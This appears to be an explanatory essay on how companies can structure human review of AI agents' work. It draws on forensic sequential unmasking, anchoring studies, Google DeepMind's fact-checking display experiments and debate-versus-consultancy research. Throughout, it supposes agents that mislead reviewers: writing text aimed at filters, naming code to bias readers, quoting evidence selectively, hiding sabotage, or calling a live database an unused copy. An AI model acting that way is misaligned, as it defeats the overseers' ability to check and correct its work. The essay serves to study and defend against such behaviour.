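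Later discussions called this low-bandwidth oversight, because little information reaches any one person. Part of its appeal is that a system with fewer possible messages has less room to search for the one that works best on its reader. A developer could also test reviewers' reactions to every message in advance if there were few enough. A form with six yes-or-no answers has only 64 possible versions, but ten words drawn freely from a vocabulary of 1,000 can form 10³⁰ sequences, too many to test for harmful effects.

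The same limit restricts what the overseer can judge. In the login example, one person could check the claim about the gateway and another the list of tests, and neither would see that the mobile app connects the two. Christiano's approach depends on people being able to break hard questions into the right easy ones, and some expertise is hard to divide this way. A good translator draws on years of reading to choose a phrase, and couldn't pass that skill on to strangers who each see three words. Supporters can reply that enough well-organized small steps may eventually reproduce any piece of reasoning, but nobody has shown this for tasks like judging a long safety report.

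The research organization Ought tested part of the idea in *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020). Ought wrote short, structured arguments for true and false claims about movie reviews. Each participant saw one step of an argument, without the review or the other steps. The method exposed some false claims because the arguments for them contained an implausible step. However, participants disagreed a lot about which steps were valid, and the researchers called the method brittle even for arguments with only a few steps.

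Longer arguments would make this worse. If each reviewer wrongly rejects 2 percent of valid steps, independently of the others, a valid argument with 20 steps has only a 0.98²⁰, or 67 percent, chance of passing. Having several people check each step would reduce these errors but take more work. Christiano proposed splitting arguments to protect people from an AI system that is trying to manipulate them, but Ought's experiment tested only comprehension without context.

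### Faulty filters and failed blinds

Filters make mistakes, and the person they protect will have trouble noticing them. In the prosecution of the Panamanian leader Manuel Noriega, a filter team passed recordings of conversations between lawyer and client to the investigators. An AI filter must read the material, so an agent could also write text to influence the filter instead of the reviewer. A weaker model might let through a sentence such as "any summary should stress that this fix is urgent". Ordinary software is safer where it can do the job. A script that copies test results from the log and lists the changed files cannot be persuaded to omit or distort anything, though it can only report what someone thought to record.

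Filtering out an AI system's influence may also mean removing evidence the reviewer needs. The persuasion experiments suggest that much of this influence comes from the system's factual claims. Removing only tone and emotional appeals would therefore leave most of it in place, but removing the factual claims would leave the reviewer with little to assess. In such cases, the company could attach the source for each claim, or withhold the agent's argument until the reviewer has made a first judgment.

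Finally, reviewers may work out what the filter removed. If they see a gap and know that the filter deletes only claims of confidence, they will guess that the missing text was one. Deleting text without leaving a mark helps, provided that reviewers know the general policy. Researchers running drug trials check for this problem by asking patients whether they think they received the drug or the placebo, although, as *Blinded experiment* notes, the result depends on how they ask. A company that hides which of two AI systems wrote a report could likewise ask its reviewers to guess. If they are right about half the time, the blinding is probably working. If they are right 80 percent of the time, the writing style may still reveal which system wrote the report, or one system may do better work, which a filter shouldn't hide.

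## In what order and form should reviewers see AI-generated material?

Reviewers eventually need to see some AI-generated material. An agent's explanation may be the quickest way to understand a code change, and reviewers who never read it could reject good work. A company can still decide when reviewers read the explanation and how much of it they see. Forensic scientists face a similar problem. A fingerprint examiner eventually has to look at the suspect's print, but may then see features in the crime-scene print that are not there.

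### The pull of a first answer

In the best-known demonstration of anchoring, the pull of a number on later estimates, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel they had rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. The number had no bearing on the question, but the median estimate was 25 percent after a 10 and 45 percent after a 65. A 55-point difference on the wheel therefore moved the estimates by 20 points, or 36 percent as much.

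People may start from the anchor and stop adjusting too soon, or the anchor may bring to mind facts that fit it. The second possibility is more worrying for AI oversight, because an AI system that gives an answer usually also supplies facts that fit it.

Early information can also change how people interpret what comes later. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* (Otgaar, De Beuf and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which students estimated the chance of a military attack from several reports. Their estimates were higher when the first report was an expert's warning of an attack, and lower when it was a friend's report that no attack was coming.

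Reviewers seem to anchor on AI answers too. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people the two most likely answers according to the language model GPT-5-mini, each with a short explanation. People tended to settle on the first answer and discount the second, even when the second was correct. The researchers observed this by reading individual cases, which is weaker evidence than an experiment that swapped the order of the answers would be.

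### Linear sequential unmasking

In 2004, FBI fingerprint examiners wrongly linked Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, to the Madrid train bombings. The first examiner marked seven points on the print from Madrid before comparing it with Mayfield's, then reinterpreted five to fit. According to an official account quoted in *Changes in latent fingerprint examiners' markup between Analysis and Comparison* (Ulery, Hicklin and colleagues, 2014), the examiners also began to "find" features that Mayfield's prints had suggested to them. Their reasoning was circular because they used the suspect's print to interpret the evidence against him. *Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI laboratory later put more emphasis on a linear approach, partly in response to this error.

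Dror, Thompson and colleagues (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, set out a version of this approach called linear sequential unmasking:

1. The examiner receives only the trace, such as a smudged print from a crime scene.
2. The examiner analyzes it and writes down what it shows.
3. The examiner records how confident they are in that analysis.
4. Only then does the examiner see the reference material, such as the suspect's print.
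5. The examiner compares the two, and may revise the first analysis within set limits and with a record of every change.

An earlier version, from 2008, let examiners change their analysis as much as they liked if they documented the changes. Dror and colleagues objected that documentation makes bias easier to see but does not prevent it. Forbidding all changes would be too strict, since the suspect's print can alert an examiner to a real mistake. As compromises, they suggested that a laboratory could cap the number of changes, or let examiners add features but not delete them. It could also let examiners freely revise tentative judgments, but forbid changes to confident ones or have a colleague check them blind.

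Recording confidence also helps identify difficult prints early. If an examiner is unsure about much of a print, several colleagues could analyze it independently and then agree on what it shows before anyone sees the suspect's print.

A later extension covers other kinds of information, such as medical records and witness statements. Experts using it should start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant, but they can disagree about what that is. Otgaar and colleagues asked 52 legal psychologists how they would assess a child's allegation of abuse, given a video of the police interview, a transcript of it and the suspect's statement. Nineteen would read the transcript before watching the video, sixteen would do the reverse, and both groups would read the suspect's statement last. Those who preferred to start with the video called it the most accurate record, while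 others worried that the child's visible emotions would sway them. *Decision-making at the crime scene* also finds it unclear how investigators could apply the method at a crime scene.

In AI oversight, the code change or activity log would correspond to the trace, and the agent's explanation to the suspect's print. But the agent usually wrote the code too, so it can influence reviewers before they reach the explanation, for example by naming a function "remove_duplicate_check" or adding a comment that says the gateway handles security. Showing the code before the explanation can't remove this influence, because it is in the code itself. Dror and colleagues recognize a similar problem with handwriting and voice samples, where the meaning of the words can bias the examiner.

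### Evidence for the bias and for the remedy

Experiments have repeatedly shown that context can change forensic judgments. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a review of 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines that found confirmation bias, the tendency to see what one expects. In an experiment cited by *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, fingerprint examiners changed 17 percent of their earlier judgments after receiving information about the case.

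The facial recognition study is closer to AI oversight because some of the misleading context came from a machine. Participants compared a criminal's face with three possible matches, none of whom was the criminal. The researchers attached similarity scores to the faces at random, and people thought the faces with higher scores looked more like the criminal. In a second task, which used random background information, people more often picked the person who had supposedly committed similar crimes. In the first task, 74 percent of participants wrongly identified someone, as did 57 percent in the second. These totals do not measure the bias, because some people would have picked a face without any misleading information.

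Some laboratories have changed their procedures because of such findings. A fingerprint service described in *Toward better AFIS practice and process in the forensic fingerprint environment* shows examiners the reference print only after they have analyzed the mark from the crime scene. It is also considering hiding the computer's similarity score and shuffling the list of candidates, though according to the article this needs more research.

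It is much less certain that the remedy makes examiners more accurate. Ulery and colleagues had 170 fingerprint examiners each judge 22 pairs of prints, using software that made them analyze the crime-scene print before they could see the other. After seeing the second print, every examiner revised some of their work, and examiners added or deleted features in 90.3 percent of the cases where they concluded that the two prints came from the same person.

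Only one of these identifications was wrong. In that case the changes were extreme, and the examiner had added nearly all of the matching features after seeing the second print. Nearly all the changes in the study accompanied correct identifications, which suggests that a company couldn't reliably catch manipulated reviewers just by looking for changed judgments. Large changes might be a better warning sign, although a single error is too little evidence to set a threshold. The study also had no comparison group that saw both prints at once, so it cannot show whether the enforced order prevented any errors.

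Merlino, Al Namer and colleagues (2019), in *A Comparison of Gaze Behavior in Sequential Versus Simultaneous Presentation of Signatures*, wrote that nobody had yet tested sequential viewing in signature comparison. Their conference abstract describes an experiment with 16 signatures but gives no results. It also mentions that laboratory studies of eyewitnesses mostly suggested that witnesses are less biased when they see the people in a police lineup one at a time, but that field studies produced mixed or contrary results.

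### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

Researchers have tested a simpler version of the idea, in which people record their own answer before seeing the AI's advice. In 2021, Zana Buçinca and colleagues tested three ways of making people think before relying on an AI system that suggested healthier ingredients for meals. People either decided before seeing the suggestion, waited for it to appear, or saw it only if they asked. Together, the results showed that people were less likely to follow wrong suggestions with these designs than when they were simply shown the suggestion and an explanation. People gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced overreliance most. Because the main result combines the three designs, it provides little evidence about the effect of deciding first on its own.

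Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues tested the effect of order more directly in 2022, with 19 veterinary radiologists who looked for abnormalities in X-rays. Those who recorded provisional findings before seeing the AI's findings agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong. They also found its advice less useful and were less likely to seek a colleague's opinion when they disagreed with it. Recording provisional findings did not make them slower.

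The radiologists therefore became more independent of the AI, but not better at telling its good advice from its bad. Both experiments are also several years old, and neither AI system could give arguments for its answer as a current language model can. An argument might overcome a reviewer's first judgment more easily than a bare label, or it might give a reviewer who has already studied the case more chances to notice a mistake.

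Judging first can also anchor reviewers to their initial answer. Otgaar and colleagues cite a study in which mock jurors who gave a tentative guilty verdict were more likely to convict at the end. This alone does not prove that the tentative verdict influenced them, because people who lean toward guilt early would often convict anyway. But a reviewer who has written "reject" may feel committed to it and defend it against a good explanation.

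A recorded first judgment has another benefit, which does not depend on making reviewers more accurate: it takes the guesswork out of correcting for a misleading influence. If a reviewer writes down a 10 percent risk, sees an AI's estimate of 2 percent and settles on 5 percent, the AI's influence is

*(final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate) = (5 − 10) / (2 − 10) = 0.625*

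The reviewer has moved 62.5 percent of the way to the AI's answer. If the AI's figure turns out to be invented, the reviewer can go back to 10 percent. The company can also compare how far reviewers move toward right answers with how far they move toward wrong ones, to see whether they use the AI's advice selectively.

### Google DeepMind's experiments on what to show

A Google DeepMind research agenda, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), warns that raters who are "spoon-fed" an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, also at Google DeepMind, studied the form of AI help rather than its order. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), they tested how much of an AI assistant's work raters should see.

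Raters judged whether sentences from Gemini, a chatbot, were accurate. The sentences came from its answers to real users. The researchers used 1,918 sentences and treated the majority verdict of three trained fact-checkers as correct. Their assistant, based on Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotes, explained what they implied and gave a verdict. Software checked that the quotes matched the search results word for word. The researchers ran the assistant 50 times on each sentence, discarded badly formatted runs, and measured its confidence as the share of the remaining runs that agreed with those runs' majority verdict.

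The assistant alone was right about 87.7 percent of the sentences, compared with 75.1 percent for the average rater among 475 online workers. But on the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62 percent or lower, the assistant was right 60.5 percent of the time, while the raters' majority verdict was right 71.3 percent of the time. Using the raters' verdicts for those sentences and the assistant's for the rest raised accuracy to 89.3 percent.

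The researchers then tested whether the assistant could help people with the sentences that were difficult for it. They split raters into ten groups, averaging 72 people each. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the assistant's work. The results below are for the same 280 sentences.

| What raters saw | Correct overall | Correct when the AI's verdict was right | Correct when it was wrong |
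|---|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 67.3% | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and selected quotes | 73.3% | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| Search results, quotes, explanation and verdict | 69.8% | 86% | About 45% |

The last figure is an estimate from the other numbers in its row and the assistant's 60.5 percent accuracy. (One caption gives the unaided average as 69.3 percent, but 67.3 fits the two figures beside it.)

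Showing raters search results and quotes helped them when the assistant's verdict was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. Adding the assistant's explanation and verdict helped more when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong, raters did significantly worse than unaided raters, even if they also saw the assistant's confidence score. Showing the verdict and confidence without an explanation also did harm (*p* = 0.042), while showing the verdict alone had no significant effect. Search results without selected quotes made no detectable difference, so the assistant's choice of quotes seems to have been useful.

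Raters who saw the explanation and verdict did slightly better on average than unaided raters, so a company that looked only at overall accuracy would miss the danger. In *Scalable Oversight*, a talk given before these results were available, Bridgers (2024) described how an average improvement can hide harm in the cases where the assistant is wrong.

The harm occurred even though the display included a warning to be careful because the assistant's work could be misleading, and a label on each verdict saying it might be incorrect. In a further experiment, raters could double their hourly pay by getting at least 80 percent right, but those who saw the explanation and verdict still did worse than unaided raters when the assistant was wrong.

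### When is it better to show only the evidence?

The best display depends on how often the AI is right. If *p* is the share of cases where its verdict is right, the expected accuracy of the two displays is

*quotes only: 79.3p + 64(1 − p)*

*with explanation and verdict: 86p + 45(1 − p)*

The second is higher when *p* is above about 74 percent. This assumes that raters would respond the same way on easier sentences, which may not be true. But Jain and colleagues also found that some fuller displays did better than quotes when the assistant was more confident.

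Average accuracy may be the wrong target for safety. An agent that is right about 99 percent of its actions would pass the threshold, so by this calculation, reviewers should see its explanations and verdicts. But the remaining 1 percent could include the sabotage that the review is meant to catch, and explanations and verdicts made raters less accurate when the AI was wrong.

The benefit of showing quotes also disappeared as raters gained experience. In a later round with raters from the same pool, unaided raters judged 74.1 percent of the difficult sentences correctly, and quotes made no significant difference. Raters who saw everything, including the confidence score, judged only 70.0 percent correctly (*p* = 0.004). A company that tested a display on new reviewers could therefore be wrong about its effect on the same people a few months later.

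The study's best overall result, 91.3 percent accuracy, came from combining the assistant's confident verdicts with majority verdicts from raters who saw quotes. The same combination with unaided raters gave 89.3 percent. But the raters who saw quotes worked later, and many could have taken part before, so practice may explain some of this two-point gain too, as Jain and colleagues acknowledge.

The results may also not apply to an agent that supplies evidence for its own request. The assistant in the study was a separate system trained to find the truth, whereas such an agent could mislead reviewers by quoting real documents and leaving out the one that counts against it. The researchers changed what raters saw but not when they saw it, so they did not test whether explanations might do less harm to people who have already recorded a judgment.

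### A test with a newer model

The 2026 experiment with GPT-5-mini covered a wider range of work, including science questions, long documents and conversations in which an AI might be deceiving someone. Xu and colleagues compared people's accuracy with and without the model's two suggested answers on 122 questions about which the model was least confident. Accuracy was 28.4 percent without the suggestions and 38.3 percent with them, about the same as the model's own 37.7 percent.

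Seeing the model's suggestions raised people's accuracy by 17.4 points when its preferred answer was right. When that answer was wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The researchers describe this as overreliance, but the evidence for it is weaker than in the Google DeepMind study, because the wrong suggestions did not make people less accurate than they were without help. One possible reason is that people also saw a second answer, which was sometimes correct.

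Xu and colleagues also tried splitting each question into smaller ones and asking people mainly about those on which the model was unsure. This did not improve accuracy at all on the three sets of questions about deception. The model tended to divide up the topic of a conversation, such as gardening advice, and never asked whether the AI in it was behaving suspiciously. (The paper is inconsistent about whether people saw the model's own answers to the smaller questions.)

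On questions about deception, the model's confidence was also no better than chance at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones. A company that sent reviewers only low-confidence cases could therefore let confident mistakes about deception through unreviewed.

### A possible review sequence

The evidence suggests an order for reviewing a risky action. Suppose an agent has removed a security check from a company's login code on the assumption that another system, the gateway, already does the same check. But the mobile app does not go through the gateway.

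| Step | In the login example | Evidence for the step |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Show the task and the raw work | A colleague's original request, the code change without the agent's comments, and a test log copied by a script | Fingerprint examiners work in this order, but its effect on accuracy is unknown |
| 2. Record a first judgment and its confidence | "40 percent likely to be safe. What else checks the token?" | Radiologists who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong |
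| 3. Show evidence and the agent's doubts, without its conclusion | The gateway's code, a list of apps that use it, and a note that nobody tested the mobile app | Quotes helped new fact-checkers but not practiced ones; nobody in these studies tested showing doubts early |
| 4. Update the judgment, then show the explanation and verdict | The agent's argument that the check is redundant | Fact-checkers who saw this without judging first did better when the AI was right and worse when it was wrong |
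| 5. Limit and record changes | A colleague who has not read the argument checks any switch from a confident rejection to approval | Dror and colleagues proposed similar limits but did not test them |

None of these studies tested the whole sequence, and the steps may not work as well together as the separate results suggest. For example, a reviewer who has already judged a change twice may pay little attention to an explanation that would have corrected a misunderstanding.

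Some details are also guesses. Asking for a probability in step 2 might leave reviewers freer to change their minds than asking them to approve or reject. In step 3, a script or a separate AI system should choose the evidence where possible, because the agent could select only evidence that supports its request. The limit in step 5 applies only to switches toward approval because wrongly approving a dangerous change usually does more damage than delaying a safe one. A reviewer who becomes more worried after reading the explanation should be free to reject the change at once.

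### Time and good advice ignored

The sequence would often take longer than reading a summary and clicking "approve". In the Google DeepMind study, every form of help increased the time raters spent on each sentence, and search results without selected quotes increased it most. Unaided raters in the first round completed about 25 ratings an hour, while those who later saw quotes completed about 15, partly because they had harder sentences. Recording a first judgment did not slow the radiologists, who had to examine the X-ray anyway, but it would add a lot of time for a reviewer who would otherwise have read only the agent's summary.

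Reviewers may not tolerate independent work on every case. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 student answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check everything and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred approaches such as looking for the AI's weaknesses or concentrating on borderline cases.

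The other drawback is that reviewers who judge first may ignore good advice. Suppose reviewers working alone would disagree with an AI system about 200 requests, and the AI is right about 170 of them. If they see its answer first, they accept it in 150 of the 170 cases where it is right and 25 of the 30 where it is wrong. If they judge first, they accept it in 120 of the cases where it is right and 15 where it is wrong. Judging first prevents 10 mistakes and causes 30, so it is worthwhile only if each mistake it prevents is more than three times as harmful as each one it causes.

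That could easily be true of deleting a customer database, where a wrong approval would destroy data and a wrong rejection would only delay the work by an afternoon. It is much less likely to be true of changing a button's color. A company could therefore reserve the full sequence for actions that are hard to undo and let reviewers read the agent's explanation first for the rest. It would have to decide which actions are hard to undo without relying on the agent's description, because an agent that called a live database an unused copy would otherwise get the quicker review.

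## Do opposing arguments or AI advisers help reviewers?

A reviewer who studies a code change carefully, in the right order and without distractions, may still not know enough to judge it. In the login example, someone has to realize that the mobile app does not go through the gateway. A second AI system could point this out, either by arguing against the first in front of the reviewer or by advising the reviewer privately. But the second system's output is also AI-generated and can mislead the reviewer too.

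### Debate and consultancy

In 2018, Irving and colleagues proposed training AI systems by having them debate each other and rewarding the one that convinces the judge. The method assumes that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie" (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*). If so, a debater that lies about the gateway will usually lose to one that exposes the lie, and training will favor honesty.

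The assumption can fail because the honest debater can't find the flaw in a false argument, or because the judge doesn't recognize the flaw when the debater points it out. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) emphasizes the second problem and tests whether rhetorical tricks give one side an advantage with human judges.

Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI system argues for one answer and the judge can question it. Experimenters assign this consultant the right answer half the time and a wrong one otherwise. Michael and colleagues describe consultancy as a worst-case version of training on human approval, because the consultant misleads people on purpose, while a system trained on approval may do so by accident. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out that a person deciding whether to accept one model's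 answer is already in a consultancy. Most reviewers today are in this position, although the systems they review are usually right more than half the time.

### The first positive results

In the 2023 experiment, judges answered questions about science fiction stories they were not allowed to read. The debaters had the stories and could reveal short quotes, which the software marked as genuine. Most of the debaters were students from New York University's debate team, who stood in for future AI systems. Judges were right 84 percent of the time after a debate and 74 percent after a consultancy (*p* = 0.04), and the debates were about a third shorter.

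When GPT-4 argued in place of the students, debate no longer had an advantage over consultancy. Judges were right 78 percent of the time after debates and 80 percent after consultancies. GPT-4 quoted less evidence than the students did and was bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87 percent) than when it argued for the right one (74 percent). Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer deceived their judges 40 percent of the time.

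Opponents seem to help judges because they have every reason to reveal evidence that a dishonest consultant would hide. In 52 percent of the judges' mistakes after human consultancies, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In 46 percent of the mistakes after human debates, the honest debater had not used the evidence well, and in 38 percent the judge had missed a clear argument. The comparison between debate and consultancy was not fully controlled, though, because the researchers added consultancy months after they began collecting debates.

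*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used similar stories and found a clear benefit from AI debaters. Human judges were right 88 percent of the time after debates between copies of GPT-4-Turbo, 78 percent after consultancies and 60 percent without help. Letting judges question the debaters made no difference to the judges' accuracy.

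Khan and colleagues also made the AI systems more persuasive, mainly by generating many versions of each argument and keeping the one a second model rated most likely to convince the judge. AI judges chose the right answer more often as debaters became more persuasive, but less often as consultants did. This is the best reason to prefer debate for training, since training on approval also makes systems more persuasive. But debate's advantage depends on the judge having something to check. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without genuine quotes, a debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story.

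Picking the most persuasive of several arguments is also a milder form of optimization than training a system to win. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) tested such training on mathematics problems, with a weaker AI model as the judge. A model trained only on the judge's approval soon learned to exploit the judge's errors, while one that had to face a critic did not and solved more problems. But the researchers had to restrict the critic, because it might otherwise have learned to exploit the judge too. Human judges have different weaknesses, so they might not resist exploitation as well.

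### Judges who already have an opinion

Reviewers often have beliefs about the systems they review, whereas people rarely have strong beliefs about the plot of an obscure science fiction story. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 68 people, half with mainstream views about COVID-19 and half with skeptical ones. Participants judged factual claims about the disease before and after a debate or consultancy with GPT-4o, which could cite reference sources. Their accuracy rose from 63.2 to 70.1 percent with debate and went from 61.4 to 60.0 percent with consultancy. The advantage of debate was 15.2 points for people with mainstream views and 4.7 points for skeptics, though the latter was not statistically significant.

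Debate mainly protected judges who had started out right. Judges with mainstream views kept about 87 percent of their correct first answers after a debate, but only about 64 percent after a consultancy. When the consultant argued for the wrong answer, they kept 39.5 percent.

In the same data, debates corrected fewer mistakes than a consultant who argued unopposed for the right answer. Among mainstream judges who started out wrong, 77.5 percent changed their minds after hearing such a consultant, compared with only about 43 percent after a debate. A reviewer who has misunderstood a good code change might therefore be better off hearing only an honest adviser than hearing a debate.

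The newest experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), used Claude Opus 4.5 as debater and consultant. The topics were little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life, and about half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic. The debaters had no hidden document to quote from. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3 to 57.6 percent (*p* = 0.028), and consultancy changed it from 51.3 to 48.8 percent.

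This is weaker evidence for debate than the title suggests. The debate group began well below 50 percent, so its judges would probably have improved even if they had learned nothing and guessed again. After the debate or consultancy, the two groups were only nine points apart. The percentages imply groups of 92 and 80 people, and chance could easily produce a gap that size.

| Experiment | Debaters and consultants | Correct after debate | Correct after consultancy | Evidence that judges saw |
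|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | 84% | 74% | Genuine quotes |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | 78% | 80% | Genuine quotes |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 88% | 78% | Genuine quotes |
| Rahman and colleagues | GPT-4o | 70.1% | 60.0% | Citations |
| Carro and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.5 | 57.6% | 48.8% | Arguments only |

Judges did best when they could see genuine quotes. The experiments also differed in their questions and in what judges already believed, so the table can't show how much the quotes contributed. Still, it would be unwise to expect 88 percent accuracy from a debate about an agent's intentions, where there may be nothing to quote.

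### Arguments whose flaw nobody can find

An honest debater can lose even with a perfect judge if the flaw in its opponent's argument is too hard to find. Suppose an AI system defends a code change with 50 claims about how parts of the program behave, all of which must be true for its argument to hold. Its opponent can detect that the conclusion is false but not which claim is false, so it has to guess when asked to name one. Beth Barnes described this obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it arose unplanned in debate experiments.

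The problem matters because the strongest versions of debate work by narrowing the dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of one AI system that writes a code change and another that criticizes it. They argue about one function, then one line of it, then the library that the line uses, until the human judge only has to check which version of the library the company is running. The judge doesn't have to read the whole change, but this works only if the critic knows where to look.

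One solution is to make the first system write out its complete argument in a form that people could check, with an answer to every plausible objection. For a large program, that would be an enormous document. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate instead:

1. The prover breaks its claim into smaller claims.
2. The estimator states how likely each smaller claim is to be true.
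3. The prover picks one of these probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low.
4. The two repeat the process on that smaller claim, until they reach a question that a person can answer.

The estimator no longer has to find the flaw. If it expects about 1 in 50 claims to be false but can't identify which, it can give each claim a probability of 98 percent. The prover has no reliable way to pick out a badly wrong probability if it can't identify the false claims either. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 claims are true is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent, so the prover's argument fails.

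An honest prover can lose in the same way. If each claim were 99.9 percent certain, the whole argument would be about 95 percent certain, so a difference of less than two points per claim decides whether the argument succeeds. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call such arguments unstable, and their method rejects them even when they are correct. An honest prover needs a more stable argument, such as a set of tests that together make a serious bug unlikely even if no single test is convincing.

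Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest prover with a stable argument can win, and that an honest estimator can defeat a false argument on average without needing much more computing power than its opponent. The July 2026 version redefines stability to correct an error in an earlier draft's main theorem. In oversight, rejecting a sound argument because it is unstable is a safer mistake than accepting a false one, but it could exclude much good work if that work can only be defended by long chains of reasoning.

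The proof also assumes that the person answers the final, small questions correctly, so it doesn't cover a debater who misleads the judge about the library version. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* allows for human mistakes by including two error rates: how often a check passes a false claim, and how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. Someone would have to measure both rates for each use.

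### When the AI is usually right

Debate has an easier rival in these experiments than it would have in practice, because the consultant is wrong half the time. In the 2023 experiment, judges were right about 60 percent of the time when a human consultant argued for the wrong answer. Their overall accuracy of 74 percent implies that they were right about 88 percent of the time when the consultant argued for the right one, if the two were equally common. Suppose the consultant had chosen its own answer and been right 90 percent of the time. The judges' accuracy would then have been

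*0.9 × 88 + 0.1 × 60 = 85.2 percent*

which is slightly above the 84 percent for debate. Yet they would still have accepted 40 percent of the wrong answers. Researchers call this arrangement, in which the AI argues for the answer it prefers, open consultancy.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, tested whether simple forms of help could make reviewers perform better. Confirmation bias might be a particular problem when people review AI answers, because those who know that a system is usually right have reason to expect its next answer to be right.

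Their first study had 192 participants, recruited online. Each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They gave a first answer, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, and then answered again. Half of them first read arguments that the model had written for both answers, in effect a one-round debate. The researchers chose the questions so that the model's own answer, when asked directly, was right on exactly three of each participant's four. (The paper's introduction to the study names GPT-4 instead, but its methods section names GPT-3.5 for the conversations.)

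| | Correct |
|---|---|
| Participants before talking to the model | 55% |
| Participants afterwards, without the two arguments | 69% |
| Participants afterwards, with the two arguments | 73% |
| The model alone | 75% |

Participants would have done better by always copying the model's answer. Those who had read both arguments moved less toward that answer than the others did. If they had started from even odds, the average shift would have brought them to about 74 percent confidence in it, compared with 83 percent for the others. They were more accurate than the others when the model was wrong (*p* < 0.001), but their overall accuracy did not improve significantly more.

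The benefit when the model was wrong is promising, because oversight exists to catch those cases. However, Recchia and colleagues had not planned this comparison, and each participant saw only one question that the model got wrong. In the test they had planned, the arguments had no significant effect on how well people could tell the model's right answers from its wrong ones. People who read both arguments also gave less accurate confidence ratings overall.

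Participants reached the right answer on only 72 of the 192 questions that the model had got wrong. In 20 of these 72 cases, the model had given the right answer during the conversation. In another 40, people caught it contradicting itself or worked out the answer from what it told them. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions may not work against a more capable or deceptive model.

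### Checking the answer online

The second study gave people more time and outside sources. Over several weeks, 106 paid freelancers answered 48 questions on similar subjects. For each question, they recorded a first estimate, read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, and did about 20 minutes of online research. They knew that GPT-4's answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". The actual figure was 75 percent. Half of the freelancers also received six questions that GPT-4 suggested they research.

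The suggested questions did not help. Participants who received them were right 73 percent of the time, compared with 74 percent for those who did not. In the first wave, participants with the questions did slightly but significantly worse. In the second, when each correct answer earned a $15 bonus, the two groups did not differ significantly. Experts judged that, on problems GPT-4 had got wrong, only 39 percent of the suggested questions were likely to lead a nonexpert toward the right answer.

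More worryingly, participants' confidence in GPT-4's answer rose after they did their research, even when the answer was wrong. Their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones, so the research was of some use. In a shorter version of the paper, also called *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) quote a participant who found "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that it must be right. But failing to find a contradiction is weak evidence when the searcher doesn't know what a contradiction would look like.

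The study does not prove that seeing the AI's answer caused this, because the questions GPT-4 got wrong may have been ones on which a web search misleads everybody. To find out, the researchers would have had to randomly assign some people to research the questions before seeing the answer. The ten people they recruited to work without AI help averaged 73 percent. Two of them did better than all 106 participants in the main study, but ten people are too few to show whether the AI's answer held the others back.

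Participants recorded an estimate before seeing GPT-4's answer, but they did so before looking anything up. A first judgment may offer little protection when it is based on so little information.

Recchia and colleagues also reexamined an encouraging result from 2022, in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people working with a language model outperformed both the model alone and people alone. On questions that tested factual knowledge, people who gave the right answer had exchanged fewer messages with the model (4.5 on average, compared with 5.6 for wrong answers). Recchia and colleagues suspect that many participants gave their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepted the model's.

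A person can score well without any real oversight by answering the questions they know and copying a model's answers to the rest. Suppose they know the answers to 30 percent of four-choice questions and guess the rest, which gives 47.5 percent correct. A model gets 60 percent right, including 60 percent of those the person knows. If the person copies the model instead of guessing, they will get 72 percent right, but they will not have caught any of the model's errors on the unfamiliar questions. Their advantage over the model disappears once it can correctly answer every question they know.

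The number of messages is only indirect evidence for this, because people probably exchange more messages about harder questions. Recchia and colleagues also found no such pattern for questions about long stories, where participants had no prior knowledge to use.

GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were 2023 models, far weaker than those of late 2026. A current model would probably answer more of the same questions correctly, so reviewers would have more reason to copy it. Its arguments for both answers might also be more useful, or more misleading. The studies therefore give no reliable estimate of how well people would oversee a current model. Their comparison is still a good one, and a company that introduces a new form of help should check whether its reviewers do better than they would by accepting every answer.

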